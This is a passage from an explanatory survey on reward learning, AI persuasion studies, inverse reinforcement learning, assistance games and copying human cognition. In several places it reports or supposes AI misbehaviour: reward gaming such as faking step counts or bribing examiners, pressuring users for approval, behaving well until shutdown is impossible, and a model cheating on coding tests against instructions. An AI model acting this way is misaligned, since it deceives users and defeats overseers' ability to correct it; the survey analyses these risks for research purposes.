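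One useful defence is to limit what the judge sees. ZeroGUI, a method for training models to operate computer screens, shows its judge screenshots of what happened but not the agent's own claim to have succeeded. It asks the judge several times and accepts the result only if every answer is yes. This protects against persuasive but false claims of success, though only for tasks that leave visible evidence.

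The easiest rewards to obtain need no outside judge. One kind rewards the model for confidence, for instance by using the log-probability of its own answer as the reward. Another rewards agreement among its answers. If five of eight attempts at a problem answer 42 and three answer 17, the five get a reward of 1 and the three get 0. The method DeepSeek uses to compare attempts then gives each 42 an advantage of +0.77 and each 17 an advantage of −1.29, which makes 42 more likely next time, whether or not it is right.

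Confidence rewards can help when the model is usually right, because they make it produce good answers more consistently. Yang and colleagues interpret the gains in mathematics and code as bringing out abilities the model already had. They report that with longer training, early improvement is often followed by overconfidence or collapse. In a system called SPELL, a verifier that learned only from its own majority votes could drift until it marked every answer correct. SPELL's developers limited the drift by testing the verifier on questions with known answers.

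Even a real improvement is weak evidence that a reward measures the right thing. In some settings, models have improved after training on random rewards, or on rewards for correct formatting alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this to what the model had already learned and to how the training algorithm behaves. A developer who sees a benchmark score rise after adding a rubric should therefore test whether a meaningless reward would raise it as much.

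### What people still supply

Yang and colleagues arrange these methods on a ladder of five levels, according to what people must keep providing while the system learns.

| Level | What people still supply | A personal assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer or judgement for every training example | The client marks each draft |
| L1 | Standards, stored in a reward model, rubric or judge | A model marks drafts against the client's written preferences |
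| L2 | Tasks and surroundings, while the reward comes from confidence, agreement, stored references or observed results | A booking counts as a success when the airline's system confirms it |
| L3 | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | The system invents diary clashes and practises solving them |
| L4 | Intentions, safety limits and independent audits | The tasks, the scoring and the assistant all change together |

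A method can span more than one level. For example, RLHF uses L0 comparisons to build an L1 reward model. Automatic marking alone doesn't move a method up a level. A program that checks sums against an answer key is still at L0, because someone has to supply an answer for every new sum. L4 is an ideal that marks the end of the survey's scale.

The ladder measures human effort, not safety or skill directly. L2 alone includes both a model that rewards its own confidence, even when it is wrong, and a model whose proofs must pass Lean, a check that its opinions can't influence. People must still make sure that the second model proves the right statement. For exceeding human level, having such an independent check seems more important than the number of human judgements saved.

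### Rewards from the world, steered by the user

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton hope to give everyday tasks an outside check like the one in Go. They point out that much in the world can be measured, including exam results, profits, heart rates and energy use. An agent could learn from these measurements without waiting for a person to judge each action, and could discover methods that no person would have approved in advance.

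The user's goal determines which measurements count. For "improve my fitness", a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one reward. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the combination in response. The agent learns quickly from the measurements, while the reward function changes slowly with the user's reports, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of practice.

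Feedback from people who have experienced the result has an advantage over ordinary RLHF. A rater comparing two travel plans can prefer one because it is better written, but a traveller who reports after the trip knows whether the hotel existed. On a podcast, Silver used the old example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He suggested that a system that noticed people's distress would change its goal before it got that far, though he didn't claim to have all the answers.

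Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give RL agents safe goals, agrees that agents of this kind could become superhuman but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he goes through the examples and asks what would earn the most reward. An agent could raise the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. It could improve the Spanish result by bribing or threatening the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user into saying they are satisfied.

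He thinks the slow loop doesn't fix the plan. Suppose the loop can choose any weighting of 100 measurements, a set of options he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every weighting, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. He is less worried about the language models of the time, which he thinks got much of their decent behaviour from imitating people. An agent trained mostly on measured rewards would lack that source of decent behaviour.

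Sutton replied on X. In an earlier talk, which Byrnes quotes, he had questioned why people already see AIs as a threat when "they don't even exist yet". A commenter on the essay argued that companies might fix this problem anyway, because an agent that games its reward is also bad at its job, and they would have to stop the gaming before they could build anything very capable.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a reward button. An owner who wants an AI to earn money can wait, check the bank account and press the button only when the money is there. That would make the AI useful without making it care about the owner. The same button would fail for AI safety research. Experts in that field have disagreed for years, so some of them must have accepted bad arguments. The AI would learn to produce work that convinces the person with the button. The commenter objected that waiting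 for people to check everything gives up much of the benefit of automation.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for agents that can deceive or coerce their users. His claim that every weighting is dangerous rests on imagined cases, and a weaker agent that annoyed its user would probably lose reward and improve, as Silver expects. But Silver and Sutton propose training superhuman agents. Their slow loop resembles repeatedly correcting a proxy, which has a guarantee only if the machine changes the world slowly and lets people change its objective. In their sketch, they don't explain how to keep a superhuman agent within those conditions.

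### When AI persuades better than experts

If approval is the reward, it matters how easily an AI can win people over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June) reports measurements of this from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The effect of each conversation is the shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat.

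| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, the AI competed with canvassers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and raised about 15 pence more per person.

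Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that also suggest factual detail is a main source of AI's persuasive power, with mixed results on tailoring the message to the listener.

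The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (*R*² of 0.89 against 0.75). Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation of 0.05).

This doesn't show that RLHF made the models persuasive, because the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information and didn't compare models before and after RLHF. The participants' situation also differed from a rater's. They were discussing policies on which reasonable people differ, and nobody paid them to find errors. A rater can stop, look something up and ask a colleague. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline does little to protect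 training, since a rating enters the reward as soon as the rater gives it.

The study makes it harder to trust approval as a sign of truth. If raters respond to information as these participants did, training on their approval will favour answers that make many claims and do little to make those claims accurate. Shorter answers and more time to judge them might weaken the effect, but the AI limited to human speed still persuaded people about as well as a coached champion debater, who can argue for either side regardless of which is true.

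Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 of the conversations. They note that transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could be used to train more persuasive models. A company that trains on its users' ratings collects similar data, pairing what the model wrote with how much people liked it.

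## Can values be inferred from behaviour?

When something is at stake, people's actions may be better evidence of what they want than what they say they approve of. For example, a client can praise a fitness plan and never follow it. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases for this reason, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same idea to AI. A system that found the objective behind someone's choices could pursue it more skillfully than the person does, and nobody would need to write the objective down.

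### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls the full version of this plan **ambitious value learning**. It aims to learn a utility function that captures what people care about by giving every possible outcome a score. An AI that maximised this score well could make the world better for people than they could themselves. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah explains that learning such a function is especially hard because it must also work in situations nobody has faced, and people haven't yet worked out how they would judge those.

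**Narrow value learning** aims only for behaviour that people want within a limited domain. Paul Christiano, who defines it slightly differently, gives examples in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner works out that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, while an ambitious learner understands the user's long-term goals well enough to keep pursuing them after the user's death.

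Most research on IRL is narrow, and much of it uses IRL for imitation learning. For example, a system infers an objective from an expert's driving, then learns to drive in a way that scores well on it. This can take fewer examples than copying the expert's movements, and it works a little better on unfamiliar roads. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that for this purpose, the inferred objective doesn't have to match what the expert really wants, as long as it produces good driving. It does have to match if the AI is supposed to outdo the expert.

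### Inferring a goal from choices

An IRL system has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out their true goal. Most methods assume instead that people choose better actions more often:

P(*a* | *s*, θ) = e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*; θ)) / Σ e^(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′; θ))

Here θ is a goal the person might have, and the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available in situation *s*. *Q* is the total reward the person can expect, given that goal, from taking action *a* now and choosing well afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that all actions are equally likely when β is close to 0, and that the person almost always picks the best one when β is very large. This model is called **Boltzmann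 rationality**, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists it among the most common models of behaviour in IRL. With two options and β = 1, it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model behind RLHF.

The system then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

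Suppose a client chooses a quiet hotel over a central one on three trips. The client cares about either quiet or location, and the hotel that offers it is worth 2 units more to them than the other. The assistant starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely.

| β | Chance that someone who wants quiet picks the quiet hotel | Belief that the client wants quiet, after three trips |
|---|---|---|
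| 1 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 12% | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same three bookings. With a β of −1, which describes a person who tends to pick what they like less, the bookings are strong evidence that the client wants to be in the centre of town. Few people choose hotels that way, but the assistant can't learn this from the bookings.

Even when the assumption about choice is right, several goals can fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a whole family of them. Let *r* be the true reward, γ the weight on the next step's reward, and *h* any function that assigns a number to each situation. Then the reward

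*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ · E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

leads to exactly the same behaviour as *r*. In effect, it pays a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes the bonus back when the person leaves. So if a client goes to the gym every morning, the system can't tell whether the gym is a pleasure in itself or a chore that leads to something better. As long as the client's options stay the same, this makes no difference. Once the assistant can offer a new option, such as a shorter workout with the same benefit, it matters a lot.

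### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano asks whether an AI without these practical limits could work out a reasonable approximation to what a person wants. The AI would have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of experiences. He calls this the **easy goal inference problem** because real systems have far less to go on, and he considers even this version wide open.

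More data can't help, since the table already contains everything. An AI that follows the table will write the person's letters exactly as the person would, and make the same bad investments. To do better, it has to depart from the table somewhere, and it decides where by using an **error model**, an account of how the person's actions differ from what the person wants. All of its improvement over the person comes from this error model. Machine learning normally improves a model by reducing its prediction errors, but here there are none left to reduce.

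A crude model of human error is good enough in a small enough domain. A driver who drifts out of the lane has made a mistake, which a model of sensible driving plus some noise describes well. Christiano doubts that anything so simple would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. An AI that tried to infer what the brain is optimising might settle on reproductive success, and then treat a mother's devotion to a severely disabled child as a planning error.

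### Cake every night

Someone eats cake every night. Here are five explanations, all of which predict the behaviour perfectly.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What would help, if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Always takes the best option | More cake |
| To avoid cake | Always takes the worst option | No cake |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing |
| To do exactly what they already do | Takes whatever is best at that moment | Leaving everything as it is |
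| Good health, and some cake | Well in the morning, badly when tired | Probably a smaller cake |

Most people would pick the last row, or perhaps the first. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the behaviour alone gives no reason to choose one row over another.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour π and includes all the person's biases. In symbols, *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on what the person wants. Watching the client in many different surroundings could eventually settle the question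 about the gym, but it can't determine the client's reward function. They also cite an earlier result that, whatever an AI does when it knows nothing about *R*, there is some *R* for which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

Infinitely many theories also fit any set of scientific observations, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple ones. Most of the paper is about why this doesn't work for inferring values. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Any explanation of the cake-eater has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. "This person wants nothing and follows this routine" adds only a few words to that description, so it is one of the simplest explanations available. The explanation in the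 fourth row of the table is about as short.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases exactly. In one experiment, people looked at the last digits of their social security number before deciding what to pay for goods. The digits influenced their decisions, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate explanation of a shopper's choices would have to include the size of this effect for each product.

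The possibility that the person hates cake is harder to rule out. For any planner *p*, there is an opposite planner −*p* that does with any reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) is only two minus signs more complex than (*p*, *R*), so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

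Mindermann and Armstrong prove the results about the short explanations and the reversed one, assuming length is measured in a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and support this with evidence of how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of questions. The theorem would not apply to a language designed to make the true explanation short, but designing one would require already knowing that explanation.

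People infer what others want all the time, and often agree with one another, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that an AI would need some of these too. This seems logically right to me, and the question then is whether anyone can supply assumptions good enough for an AI that is meant to do better than people.

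### How accurate must the error model be?

An error model that is nearly right might be good enough. Skalse and Abate studied this because they think no realistic model will ever be exact. An exact model would require a full account of how human preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. How much error IRL tolerates depends on the model it starts from. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that a system that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best behaviour, given enough data, if the action the person takes most often is the best one. This condition fails for someone who eats cake every night and regrets it. The paper also cites a proof that, where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost unlimited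 error in the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate report experiments in which better models of behaviour reduced the error in the reward.

Even if the person makes no mistakes, the same choice can have different motives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

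They prove that confusing the two can lead to the worst possible outcome. Their example has three abstract states, which a holiday can illustrate. Suppose a holiday is worth 20, the day of airport queues before it is worth −1, and about 100 ordinary days worth 0 must pass between trips. The client keeps joining the queue, so the system assigns queueing itself a small reward, say +1. Under this learned reward, a cycle of waiting, queueing and travelling earns 21 points in 102 days, or about 0.2 a day, while queueing forever earns 1 a day. An AI that maximised the learned reward would therefore keep the client in the queue forever, at a true value of −1 a day.

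The usual way of learning a reward from people's choices assumes that they compare only what happens within the options they see. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also consider what each option will lead to, the method can mistake a means for an end. They expect real cases to be less clear-cut than their example, and haven't proved how widely the result applies.

People may also still be learning to choose well while the system watches them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that, in general, the observer can then recover only the action the person prefers in each situation, not how the alternatives compare. An assistant would learn a client's favourite restaurant but not where to book when it is full. Stronger assumptions such as Boltzmann rationality let the observer infer more, but the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have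 to estimate the value of every action exactly. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adds that a biased user in one environment can behave just like an unbiased user in another with a different scale, so watching alone can't reveal the bias.

### D-REX: beating the demonstrator at video games

IRL can outperform the demonstrator, given a suitable assumption about the demonstrator's mistakes. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a system that assumes only that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding random actions worsens performance.

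D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs that policy at several levels of noise, with more random actions at each level. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, which produces many ranked examples without anyone having to rank them. From these it learns a reward function, much as a reward model learns from human comparisons. The features that mattered are probably the ones the noise destroys, not the ones that stay the same at every level. Finally, D-REX trains a new policy by RL on the learned reward.

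The new policy beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, which were two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Some of the scores were:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 188 | 973 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 |

The demonstrators were partly trained RL programs, not people. Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, and the very high Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game. Still, D-REX had no access to the true scores during training, and on most tasks it clearly inferred something about the goal the demonstrator was failing to reach.

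Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which the learner is sure to do better than the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible result must be greater than

ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

where ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward and ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the ideal. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is never off by more than 0.01, the second term is 2. A poor player falls short by much more than that, and leaves plenty of room for errors in the reward. The better the demonstrator, the more accurate the learned reward has to be for this guarantee to hold, which is bad news for anyone hoping to surpass the best human experts.

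The assumption about noise is itself an error model, and it fails when mistakes are systematic. If D-REX were applied to the cake-eater, its noisy copies would sometimes skip the cake. It would rank those evenings lower and infer that the person wants cake. In Atari games, researchers can check the inference against the game's true score, but a client's life has no such score to check against.

### Learning when people are reliable

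One reply to Mindermann and Armstrong is to supply the missing assumptions by studying people in cases where their goals are known. Someone who loses a game played for money presumably wanted to win, so the losing moves show how that person makes mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described work on learning human biases, such as discounting the future more than seems rational, instead of assuming them. Skalse and Abate say this work ran into significant practical difficulties.

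Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward the person was pursuing, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of biases. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture that only points at the goal. They prove that, with enough data, the method does as well as the information in the behaviour allows. It came close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark for inferring rewards from flawed behaviour, and it worked with demonstrations of any quality on simulated robot tasks.

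This needs training examples with known rewards, and people must behave the same way when the system is in use as they did in those examples. Both conditions are realistic for a robot arm that has to put an object where someone wants it. For ambitious value learning, somebody would have to label a large number of lives with what each person truly wanted. The mistakes people make at cards also may not predict well the mistakes they make about careers or marriages.

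### Asking what people would want after reflection

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also applies to what people say, because speech is behaviour. If the cake-eater tells the AI, "I wish I ate less cake," believing the statement requires assuming that people are more reliable when they talk about their lives than when they choose what to eat.

That assumption is plausible, and more so if people have time to think. Christiano suggests defining an outcome as valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. The AI would then only need to help the person deliberate, by providing time, advisers and tools, and by correcting mistakes the person would readily recognise. It wouldn't need a theory of the good life, and learning the person's short-term aims might be enough for it to help in this way.

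Reflection on one's values may have no single end point. Mindermann and Armstrong say that philosophical proposals of this kind, such as John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", have all been underdefined and disputed. They also cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. If a person's conclusions depend on which argument they hear first, somebody has to choose the order. An AI that persuades better than champion debaters would have great influence over the result, and a rule against manipulation has to distinguish manipulation from good argument. People don't fully know how they want others to change their minds, so even their views about reflection may be mistaken.

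### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, and two people who behave identically could still want different things. Someone may hide a wish so thoroughly, out of shame or habit, that it never affects anything they say or do. Brain data might still reveal it. Such data could also show whether a choice came from careful thought or from a craving, which would help with the cake example.

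But a brain scan doesn't show which circuits are values and which are mistakes. Someone has to decide whether a craving is part of what the person wants or an obstacle to it, which is the same normative question again. Mindermann and Armstrong connect their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are is enough to establish how they ought to be. That point applies to descriptions of neurons too. Christiano thinks cognitive science might eventually provide an answer, but is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

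### Keeping the AI uncertain

**Assistance games** are meant to make the AI useful before it has worked out what the person wants. In the definition used in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a person and an AI act in the same world and share one reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the situation *s*, the person's action *a*ᴴ, the AI's action *a*ᴿ and the goal θ, which only the person knows. The AI tries to maximise the total reward while learning about θ from what the person does.

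Under these rules, the AI has a reason to ask the client. Suppose it could book a trip worth 10 if the client likes it and −20 if not, and that asking subtracts 1 for the client's time.

| AI's confidence that the client will like the trip | Book without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |

If the AI is 60% confident that the client will like a trip, it asks the client before going ahead. It has no reason to deceive the client into approving, because its reward depends on whether the trip is good, not on what the client says about it. This is the main advantage over RLHF. At 99% confidence the AI stops asking, which is fine if that confidence is justified. If the confidence comes from a wrong model of the client's errors, the AI will go ahead with a trip the client hates.

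Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in an environment based on Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans the person has in mind. Their system, AssistanceZero, adapts the search that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used for board games. Its network also predicts the person's next actions and the reward, so it can plan while uncertain about the goal. They tested it on new houses with a simulated human builder.

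| Builder's partner | House completed | Builder's own placing and breaking of blocks | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Assistant trained with ordinary RL | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks, though nobody had programmed it to respond that way.

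The results show that an AI can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions and usefully fill in the rest, but not that it can infer values. During training, a program knew the plan of each house and could score every block exactly, whereas no program has a plan of a good life to score against. The method also needs an accurate model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant could perform poorly with real people if this model is wrong, so assistance games still depend on an error model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this explicit by assuming, in its own version of the game, that both players know the range of human tastes and the amount of noise in human choices.

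Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that people can correct the AI, either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with two target shapes made of blocks. At one point the person can put the next block on the side or on top. For shape A, only the side is right. For shape B, both are equally good. Someone who wants A will put the block on the side, which is twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot's belief in A was *b*, it rises to at most

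2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* was 0.2, the new value is 0.33, so the robot still gives B the higher probability and completes B. If *b* started below one third, the person can do nothing at that point to stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

To address this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted B would have put the block on top, since this leaves no doubt, so a block on the side must mean A. They prove that, for a limited class of games, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy. Critics of such robots worry about users who aren't trying to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to what these users do, which gives users more control. They tested the method on a simple block-building task, which is very different from correcting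 a superhuman planner.

### What language models already know

Mindermann and Armstrong wrote when few AI systems had learned much about people. Current language models have been trained on an enormous number of diaries, novels, court judgements and letters of regret, which record what people did and what they and others thought of it afterwards. If people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, their writing is full of those assumptions, and a model that predicts the writing has probably learned many of them. Most models could explain that someone who eats cake every night and complains about it would probably like help to stop. A developer might then need only a few examples to direct the model towards what it has already learned, instead of deriving values from raw behaviour.

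This may be the best available answer to the cake-hater problem. A sensible model would not describe someone as a cake-hater, because people hardly ever describe each other that way. But text contains its writers' normative assumptions, including the mistaken ones. A system that learned to judge outcomes as well as people do could still outperform them by finding better outcomes, but it would have no obvious way of noticing where human judgement is wrong.

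A model can also know what people want without acting on it. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes cheated on coding tests even when the prompt told it not to, and it very likely understood the instruction. *From Observation to Intervention* describes how models that maximise immediate approval learn to repeat the user's initial assumptions, which can keep the user from ever finding out that those assumptions are false. Such a model may know what the user would want on reflection, but training has rewarded it for immediate approval instead.

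### Settling for narrower values

Christiano thinks researchers have been too quick to dismiss narrow value learning. Some narrow goals are useful almost regardless of what else a person wants, such as understanding the world better, acquiring resources, or staying in control of one's AI systems. An AI could use its full abilities to pursue these goals and let the people who own the resources settle the hard questions about what they are for. It could also keep asking its users what they want as circumstances change, so it wouldn't need to predict how they would judge a distant future.

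He acknowledges the objection that a sufficiently capable AI will make much better long-term plans than any human, and that people will eventually want to use them. Even the modest version requires a robust idea of what it means for a person to be in control. If an AI arranges its owner's affairs so well that the owner approves every proposal without understanding any of them, a system trained on ordinary examples of control may not be able to tell whether the owner is still in control.

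## How closely can human thinking be copied, and is a copy safe?

An AI that copied a wise and decent person's thinking closely enough to reach the same conclusions would also copy that person's values, without anyone having to write them down or infer them. It would copy the person's mistakes too. How well this could work and how safe it would be depend on what the developer copies.

| What to copy | Data it needs | What it would preserve |
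|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as choices and answers | Records of what people did in each situation | Behaviour in situations like the recorded ones |
| Written reasoning | Worked solutions, drafts, people thinking aloud | The steps people put into words, which may carry over to new problems |
| The workings of the brain | A map of the neurons and their connections, with recordings of their activity | In principle everything, including habits and values the person can't describe |

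### Copying choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, the broadest attempt to copy people's choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people. In one experiment people choose between slot machines, and in another they say whether a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

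The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data wasn't used in its training. Judging by its average loss, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made. Llama without the extra training gave it 56%, and models psychologists had designed for each task gave it 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also improved on Llama in kinds of experiment missing from its training, though sometimes not by much. On logic questions from the law school admission test, for example, the typical probability was 15% for Llama and 19% for Centaur.

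In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was always given the person's actual earlier choices. This is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone plays one slot machine for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the other for the next 50. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts every choice after the first except the switch, but a simulated player that follows the rule never switches.

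Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur make its own choices in a game like this. In some runs it never switched. Ordinary Llama was worse at prediction, but its switching was closer to that of a simple simulated learner, which was the standard of comparison in this game rather than people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find out, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and a human-like average score on the same game, so the two teams partly disagree.

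Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose option J. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. On two of the tasks, it did so even when given only people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. I think this is slightly too strong, because Centaur was trained to predict what people did, and their earlier choices showed that they weren't always choosing J. Its predictions also got worse without the proper instructions. But people's behaviour depends heavily on what they think they are supposed to do, so a copy that can largely do without the instructions is likely to go wrong on a new task.

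Centaur also seems to work quite differently from a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

An imperfect copy can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), who include both makers and critics of Centaur, had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products and test them only on Centaur. They then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people. The best theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories, and 0.018 for theories that the same system had found by testing people. They attribute this to Centaur only having to be right where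 the theories differed. They advise going back to human participants when an experiment is very different from anything in Centaur's training.

The copy is accurate in situations similar to those in its data and unreliable in others. It also copies the average volunteer in a laboratory task, and nobody has comparable records of a wise person making thousands of important decisions.

### Copying written reasoning

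Language models first learn to reason from human text, including proofs, worked exercises and arguments in online forums. This is a biased sample of human thought, because people usually publish the approach that worked and leave out the failed attempts. Still, a model that copies the published steps can apply them to a problem nobody has written about, and a reader can check each step.

RL then changes the reasoning, because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't favour steps that a person could follow. The text stays human-like because the model started from human text, and because developers often penalise drift from the starting model. These influences were weaker in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went straight to RL without first training on worked examples of long reasoning. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for using a single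 language made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

AlphaGo Zero played better than the network trained on human games but was worse at predicting human moves, which suggests that RL makes a model less humanlike if it continues for long enough. Language models have probably not gone that far. The 2026 study traced one model's gains to a few decisions per solution, which implies that most of each solution still followed patterns from before RL.

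*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues in its discussion of Centaur that two systems can behave the same way while using completely different mechanisms, so researchers have to compare the mechanisms as well. A model's written reasoning is also an output, and even if it reads exactly like a person's, its steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

### Copying the brain

A **brain emulation** is a computer model that matches a brain's parts and how they affect one another, at a chosen level of detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues surveys the field. According to its summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that fits both.

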